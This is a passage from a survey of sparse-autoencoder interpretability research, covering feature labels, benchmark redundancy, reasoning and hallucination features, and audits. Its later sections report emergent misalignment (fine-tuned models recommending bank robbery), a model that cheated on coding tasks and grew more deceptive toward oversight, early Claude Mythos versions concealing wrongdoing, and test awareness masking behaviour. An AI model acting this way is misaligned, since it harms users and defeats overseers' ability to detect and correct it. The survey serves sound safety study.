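Three separate features picked up that one phrase, so here too the number of findings overstates the number of distinct discoveries. The choice of *k* also matters, because Carlson had not registered the analysis in advance. Someone who tries *k* = 1, finds little of interest and then moves to *k* = 5 has a weaker guarantee than the formula suggests.

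The guarantee also applies only to the features, not to their labels. Carlson had one language model write the labels and another use them to predict whether each feature was active in held-out texts, which made up 10–20% of the total. A label counted as good if more than 75% of the predictions were right. This threshold is too easy to meet for rare features. If a feature is active in 10% of texts, a label that leads the model to predict "inactive" every time is right 90% of the time. Precision and recall, which Carlson defines but does not report for these experiments, would reveal this failure. The email experiment also had only about 30 held-out texts, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

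### Findings that are real but misleading

A held-out test can't catch a pattern that is present in both halves of the data for an uninteresting reason. For example, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) examines SAE features from ClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, on hospital discharge notes. Some features responded to line breaks, list markers and section headings, and others to the placeholders that replace patients' personal details. These features may well predict what happens to a patient, for instance because staff write longer notes about sicker people, but they aren't direct evidence about the patient's body. Because the researchers could interpret the features, they could see that these were irrelevant and subtract their contributions while fine-tuning the model.

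The speeches have a similar problem. In Movva and colleagues' results, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which senators use to move business along. Republicans used it more because they controlled the Senate at the time and so managed its schedule, not because of what they believed.

Analysts can deal with some of these cases by comparing similar texts, such as speeches on the same subject. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) makes this adjustment when selecting features. In speeches from Congress, requests for unanimous consent were still associated with Republicans after the adjustment. But a hypothesis that strongly linked criticism of unfair procedures to Democrats appeared only without it. The adjustment accounts only for background factors that the analyst thinks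 to include.

Even in the headline data, where readers were randomly assigned a version, the versions were not written to differ in only one concept. A headline that mentions surprise may also be shorter or more personal than the other version. Showing that surprise itself attracts clicks would require pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

Screening can also miss real patterns, because it can find only what the SAE has captured. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) measured this for party differences in tweets by comparing classifiers trained on a language model's activations with classifiers trained on SAE features. With 64 features active at once, the features held most but not all of the information about party at layer 18, and less at earlier layers. An analyst can run the same comparison before screening. If the classifiers trained on features do much worse,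 then finding no pattern in the screening is only weak evidence that none exists.

Peng and colleagues describe a later study, also led by Movva, of the data that developers use to train chatbots, in which people choose the better of two answers. The researchers looked for features of the answers that predicted people's choices. People chose toxic answers unusually often and answers that stressed environmental sustainability unusually rarely. A developer would want to know this before training a model to produce what people prefer, but would be unlikely to have tested for either pattern.

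### Editing a search query

Search engines for documents often compare embeddings. They turn the query into a vector and return the documents whose vectors point in the most similar direction. If the results are slightly off, the user can only reword the query and try again. O'Neill and colleagues used the labelled features of their SAEs on paper abstracts to give users a more direct control. A user can see which features are active in the query, lower one and raise another. If *e* is the query's embedding, the edited version is

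e′ = e − z_i d_i + λ d_j

where z_i is the value of the feature to remove, d_i and d_j are the decoder directions of the two features, and λ sets how strongly to add the second.

To test this, the group took 50 real questions in astrophysics and 50 in machine learning, and retrieved the ten closest papers for each. They then set a randomly chosen active feature to zero, raised an unrelated one to a value between 0 and 5, and retrieved ten papers again. They used only features whose labels had an F1 and a correlation above 0.9. A language model compared the two lists of papers and chose from five options which features had gone up or down. For comparison, another language model rewrote the text of the query to make the same change.

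A stronger edit is easier to notice but moves the query further from what the user asked, so the group compared the methods at equal cosine similarity to the original query. At a similarity of 0.75, the judge was right about 20% more often for feature edits than for rewritten queries. An edit that lowers the similarity to 0.75 is already large. If the change is at right angles to the original embedding, it is 0.88 times as long as that embedding.

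O'Neill and colleagues also raised or lowered whole feature families. The judge recognised these changes about as accurately as changes to single features, but the family changes did better than rewriting only when the family was lowered. The group suggests that removing a broad topic means removing all its subtopics, while adding one doesn't require every subtopic to be present. For example, a paper can be about galaxies without covering every type.

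This experiment is an exception to Peng and colleagues' division, because both concepts are known before the edit. Prompting worked better than features for steering, but features may work better than words here because the user can change a feature's value by as little as they like, while a new phrase can shift the whole meaning of a short query.

However, the experiment tested only whether a language model could tell what had changed. No researcher judged whether the papers were relevant, and users would rarely want edits to random pairs of features. With only 50 queries, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar method, which reorders search results by setting chosen features of a sentence embedding to fixed values, without retraining the embedding model.

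### Comparing benchmarks by their features

Some analyses of text collections don't need labels. Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are collections of questions, and often run many of them on every new version. *Qwen-Scope* uses features to look for redundant questions and benchmarks. For example, popular mathematics benchmarks include the questions of what percentage of Candy's spools of thread are blue and what percentage of Gina's socks are red. A model that can answer one can almost certainly answer the other.

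The direct way to measure redundancy is to test many models on the whole benchmark, then on random subsets of every size, and see how well the subsets preserve the ranking of the models. The Qwen team wanted to avoid the cost of testing the models. They ran each question through a single model and recorded which SAE features were active at its last token. They then calculated

feature redundancy = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / F

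where N is the number of questions, F is the number of different features that the whole benchmark activates, and c_n is the average share of these features that n random questions activate.

Suppose a benchmark has three questions. The first two each activate features 1 and 2, and the third activates features 1 and 3. One question covers two of the three features, or 0.67. Two questions cover 0.89 on average, and all three cover everything. The redundancy is the mean of these coverages, (0.67 + 0.89 + 1)/3, or 0.85. If each question instead activated two features that no other question did, the coverages would be 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the redundancy would be 0.67.

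Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the direct one, which the team based on 26 versions of a model from different training stages and mixtures. Part of this agreement could come from size, since both measures tend to rise with the number of questions. But size is not the whole explanation, because GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, came out as more redundant than a general-knowledge benchmark of 3,000 questions, while SuperGPQA had low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. The team did not report how well the number of questions alone predicts redundancy, the natural baseline.

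To compare two benchmarks, the team calculated the share of one benchmark's features that the other also activates. MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K activated only 10% of MATH's. Both percentages are based on the same shared features, so MATH must activate about six times as many features as GSM8K. A benchmark that activates so many features will activate a large share of almost any other benchmark's features, whether or not the two test the same skills.

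The team then checked whether benchmarks with similar features also give similar results. For each of 28 pairs, they divided the number of shared features by the smaller benchmark's total number of features, and compared this with how closely the models' scores on the two benchmarks agreed. The correlation was 0.68. Models trained for longer tend to do better on everything, which makes unrelated benchmarks look alike, so the team removed the effect of general ability, as measured by the benchmark MMLU. The correlation then rose to 0.76. The 28 pairs come from only eight benchmarks, so they provide much less evidence than 28 independent comparisons would.

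These results don't fully support the team's conclusion that a developer who already uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K, because 37% of GSM8K's features don't appear in MATH and some of them may reflect skills that MATH does not test. A developer can settle the question by ranking a few existing models with and without GSM8K. The team limits its redundancy measure to ranking models quickly during development, and notes that repeated questions are useful when the aim is a precise score.

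## What features have shown about how models behave

Researchers can compare two models by giving both the same prompts and checking which features are more active in one of them. This has helped explain a strange effect of fine-tuning. Other studies have looked for the features behind step-by-step reasoning and made-up answers. AI companies have also used features to examine their own models.

### How narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

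In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on good advice did not misbehave like this.

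Bad advice about cars doesn't teach a model to recommend bank robbery, so the group looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's activations. They used an SAE on its middle layer, with 2.1 million features:

1. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 prompts that might lead to harmful answers, and recorded each feature's average activation.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
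3. They raised each of these features in the original model, and had a judging model grade the answers for malicious or illegal content. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment, and found that lowering them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
5. They interpreted these ten features from the texts that activated them most.

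The feature with the largest effect, which the group called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responded to jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. Because these characters also behave badly in other ways, the model's answers change on other subjects too.

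Raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while raising a satire feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. The comparison between these models used only one training run per dataset.

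Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's December 2025 *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. The one that fell furthest was active on explanatory text and on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Raising its activation brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Lowering such features in the original model had little effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona feature can cause it.

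All these experiments add large vectors to the activations. In the last one, the added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. They show what a feature's direction can do to a model, but they tell us less about how much the feature contributed to the fine-tuned model's behaviour. A more direct test would set the toxic persona feature in the original model to the value it takes in the fine-tuned one, and measure how much misalignment results.

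### Persona features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, so that features that merely respond to medical or legal text would cancel out. They then looked at the features that had changed most, picked 25 to 39 per model based on their labels, and steered with each.

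The table shows the highest share of misaligned answers each method caused. The steering figures exclude strengths at which more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

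The feature behind the 62.1% responded to attempts to put a model into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. These rates come from 30 answers to each of eight questions. The group also used those answers to choose the best steering strength, which probably inflates the steering results a little.

Strong steering might make a model misbehave whichever feature one raises, so the group also steered each model with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool of features that fine-tuning had strengthened. The best rate for each random feature averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the hand-picked features. The labels therefore helped to find features that affect behaviour, while the size of the change in activation did not predict a feature's effect. The comparison is weaker because promising hand-picked features got extra trials at intermediate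 strengths, and because the reported averages leave out Gemma 3 27B, the model with the most striking result.

In Llama, raising a feature for the assistant describing its own role also reduced misalignment after medical fine-tuning, cutting the share of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, lowering the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably reduce it, so a model can have more than one way of producing the same behaviour.

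Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found persona directions without an SAE. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The differences between the activations defined a small subspace. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

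This is good evidence that the relevant directions exist before the harmful fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that they are specific to broad misbehaviour, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. The random control is also weak, because a few random directions out of 5,120 carry little of what the model uses, and removing them should do little harm in any case. A better control would remove another subspace that the model relies on equally heavily.

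Nadaf's method requires researchers to already suspect a persona. Wang and colleagues say they reached their hypotheses faster with the SAE than with simpler methods. This fits Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows what to look for.

### Tracing persona features to web pages

If persona features exist before fine-tuning, the model must have learned them from earlier training. Vetter and colleagues therefore looked for the kinds of text that activate them. They sampled a million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, from an open pretraining dataset. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation.

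Some features were most active on descriptions of villains, many from fan sites, and others on accounts of coercion and control. Features for sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any topic. These examples show what kind of text may have shaped the features, but not which documents did, because the four models' actual training data are not public.

The group then tested whether such pages cause misalignment. They gave each page a matching user request and removed web clutter, but kept the original wording. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new request and answer inspired by the page. They repeated this with random pages. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate.

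| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages that activate the feature | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Synthetic answers based on those pages | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| Synthetic answers based on random pages | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The human-written pages also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, so even the low misalignment rates they produced don't show coherent misalignment. Synthetic answers worked better, including when the pages came from the other model's feature. Text about villains may therefore not be enough, and the model may need examples in which the assistant itself talks like a villain. The experiment doesn't rule out that some other property of machine-written text explains the difference.

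Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the pages matters more than the format. Their results support this for Gemma 3, where random pages account for 4.0 of the 10.4 points, but not for Gemma 2, where they account for 3.8 of the 6.3 points.

### Whether reasoning features track reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, often with phrases like "wait" or "let me check". In 2025, Galichin and colleagues looked for the features behind this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Galichin's group started from a list of words typical of reasoning and selected features that were active mainly on those words. Other groups selected features that were more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, and found that increasing these features'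 activations made models reason longer and more confidently.

A feature that only detects the word "wait" would pass either selection method. Increasing its activation could also make a model write "wait" more often and so produce longer answers, even if the feature doesn't represent any reasoning.

Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect such features. Suppose an activation has two parts, each of length 2. The part for a cue word lies along one direction, while the part for the reasoning is spread evenly over 100 directions, at 0.2 each. If the SAE has a feature for every direction, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.5 shrinks each value by 0.25, so the cue word keeps a value of 1.75 and all 100 reasoning values fall to zero. The group proves a similar result for TopK. A real SAE could learn directions for common combinations, so the example shows how the problem could arise but doesn't measure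 how often it does.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset across six models. For each combination, the group took the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text and tested them in two stages.

In the first stage, researchers took a few of the words or short phrases that most activated a feature and inserted them into ordinary text. This significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and using the best result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main results, 23% to 66% of features had large increases of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

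The second stage covered 248 features that the inserted words had not clearly activated. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, then had up to ten rounds of attempts to write two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should activate the feature, and a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept its meaning but should leave the feature inactive. No feature passed this stage, and many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

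This is strong evidence that selecting features by comparing reasoning with ordinary text mostly finds features that respond to typical wording, but it doesn't show that models lack reasoning features. The second test is very strict, because a feature fails if a determined search finds a few exceptions, and even the Arabic-script feature stayed inactive on some Arabic text. The test would be more convincing if a feature with a well-established meaning had passed it. Reasoning could also involve many features at once, as the group acknowledges.

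Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features, at twice their maximum activation. None improved accuracy on difficult mathematics or science questions. One lowered accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering that strong probably damaged the answers in general, so we can learn little about reasoning from it.

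### Thinking switched on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with itself avoids some of the problems with comparing different texts. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (August 2026), Cheng, Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve the same mathematics problems in two modes, one where it reasoned before answering and one where it was required to leave the reasoning space empty. They trained a separate TopK SAE on activations from each mode.

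With thinking on, one feature accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems. It was active on calculations and phrases like "Wait, let's see". With thinking off, the leading feature accounted for only 37 and mostly responded to mathematical formatting. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking relies on a stable set of features, while direct answering uses different ones depending on the problem. But on hard problems, a single feature accounted for all 100 in both modes.

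The evidence on wording is also mixed. On easy problems, reasoning words made up 6.1% of the tokens that activated the leading features when thinking was on and 2.9% when it was off. On medium problems, the shares were 5.5% and 5.3%.

The group then suppressed the three features with the highest total activation while the model was thinking. The table shows the effects of each.

| Suppressed feature | Output length | Words such as "wait" and "maybe", per 1,000 tokens | Final answers still in the required format |
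|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +454% | +34.2 | 0% |
| 4416 | +410% | −19.4 | 10% |
| 8893 | +107% | −4.3 | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues interpret the longer output as an attempt to compensate for disrupted reasoning. They take the loss of formatting as a sign that the same features support both reasoning and mathematical notation. General damage to the model is a simpler explanation, since the text also became much more repetitive. The three features were the most active of about 65,000, and Cheng and colleagues report no comparison with equally active features chosen at random. The three features may even help rebuild a dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan found in a related model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

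Some of the differences between the modes could come from the two SAEs, which differed in their training text, batch size and number of passes. Training one SAE on both modes would let an analyst compare the same features directly.

### Recognising a name and making up an answer

When a model lacks information about a person or film, it may reply "I don't know" or invent an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 2B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

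One feature was mainly active on known names and another on unknown names, across all four categories. In the chat version of the model, raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every question about an unknown name. Raising the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. Many readers took this as evidence that these features determine whether the model answers.

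*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, October 2026) tested that conclusion. It reproduced the original result, with steering making the model decline 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. But this steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activation itself, so Che and Li also set the "unknown" feature, at the last token of the name, to a value near the top of its normal range. This raised the share of questions declined by only 1.5 points, which is within the noise. Setting the feature to the extreme value that steering reaches raised the share by 12 points.

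The "known" feature failed a similar test. Gemma answered questions more accurately when they used a game's common name, Battlefield Play4Free, than when they used the abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and made the "known" feature more active. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points.

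Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown names and swapped feature values between them. For copying the value from the unknown name into the question about the known one, they calculated

share reproduced = increase in declined answers / natural difference between the questions

Gemma's rate of declining to answer was 27.7 percentage points higher for questions about unknown names than for questions about known ones. A share of 0.12 therefore means that the copied value raised that rate by about 3.3 points. For the reverse swap, the share is how much of the difference disappears. Two comparisons in the table use the difference between average activations for known and unknown names instead of an SAE. The last row is about a different behaviour, choosing a singular or plural verb.

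| What they swapped | Share reproduced | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference in averages, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference in averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 verb-agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

None of the four single-feature results was distinguishable from zero. The last row shows that many SAE features together, at their natural values, can account for almost all of a behaviour, at least for a simple grammatical choice in a very small model.

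The two name features still detect whether a name is familiar to Gemma, and one of them can make it decline to answer, but Gemma doesn't seem to rely mainly on either. The study had only 148 pairs for Gemma, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. It also made its change at only one token, while the original steering also covered every later token of the prompt. Gemma might use the feature at those later tokens, or other components might compensate for the change.

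Che and Li cite two other 2026 studies with similar findings. One found that the direction that detects invented names can differ from the one that makes a model refuse. The other found that steering a single feature in a Qwen model did not make the model's confidence more accurate, and that removing several features led it to make up more answers.

Other work looks for features of the made-up answers themselves. *HalluSAE* (2026) identifies four features that were active only on false answers in its sample. Two were linked to wrong numbers and two to giving one name in place of another. The paper calls them "hallucination-driving", but their activity alone can't show that they cause false answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested an adapted version of HalluSAE, and it barely beat random features at predicting errors.

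*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses features to detect answers that the supplied documents don't support. To test one feature's label, the researchers had a model predict the feature's activation on 24 texts from the label alone. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67. This suggests the label is reasonable, but it doesn't test whether the feature contributes to unsupported answers.

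*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* tested whether models make up answers by filling gaps with a plausible story, as some researchers think. If so, removing features associated with storytelling should make false answers less likely. The study removed 2,529 such features from Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 from Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the effects with those of removing equal numbers of random features. The storytelling features mattered more than the random ones for completing stories and answering questions about them, but removing them had mixed effects on three benchmarks of false or unsupported answers. The random features were not matched to the storytelling features in activity, so the comparison may exaggerate how specific the effects on stories were.

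### Features in laboratories' own audits

Developers can test a model's safety directly through its behaviour, so examining features is worthwhile only if it adds to what those tests show. The best evidence that it does comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that contained insecure code or bad health advice. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, while the behavioural test found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

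The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

In both cases, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already found it with prompts that revealed the misbehaviour. They partly addressed this by ranking features using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, where someone reading the labels might notice them. An auditor would also need to know how often the feature's activation rises after harmless training, such as fine-tuning on crime fiction.

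Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared good and bad answers from a single model, using attribution to rank the features behind them. Unlike comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, this requires only one version of the model. They studied a model trained on false health information and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, they found more features that could change the behaviour this way than by comparing activations with a separate, well-behaved model.

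The same feature had the largest effect of any tested in both studies. Raising it increased misaligned answers by 53 percentage points and undesirable endorsements by 40, and made the model's language aggressive and extreme. The feature was most active on heated political writing. Behavioural tests alone would not have suggested that the two problems were connected. But provocative language could raise the scores on the two tests for different reasons, so a shared feature doesn't prove that the problems have a single cause.

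Auditors can also give features to an AI agent that investigates the model for them. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, one of the agent's tools lists features active in Llama 3.3 70B on 50 fixed prompts. The tool takes the 50 strongest features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removes those that concern only syntax or other low-level patterns, and drops tokens whose remaining features don't form a coherent group. This filtering makes the list manageable, but it could remove an unusual feature that doesn't fit with the others at its token before the agent sees it.

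Anthropic used SAE features in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in two episodes where early versions of the model covered up wrongdoing. In one case, features labelled as about backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware were active while the model found and exploited a trick that it called "sneaky".

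These features support the view that the model represented its actions as illicit, though its use of the word "sneaky" had already suggested this. A feature for software vulnerabilities would probably also be active if the model found the same flaw and reported it honestly. Comparing the two cases would show which features respond to concealment and which respond only to the subject matter.

Such audits are also used to check whether a model represents its situation as a test, because its good behaviour may then not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* already had a section on this in 2025. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked in Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs of test awareness that were absent from its output, then suppressed those representations to see whether its behaviour changed.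 The measurements of test awareness came from methods other than SAEs, including directions computed from contrasting examples, so they are evidence for examining activations in an audit but not for using an SAE to do it.
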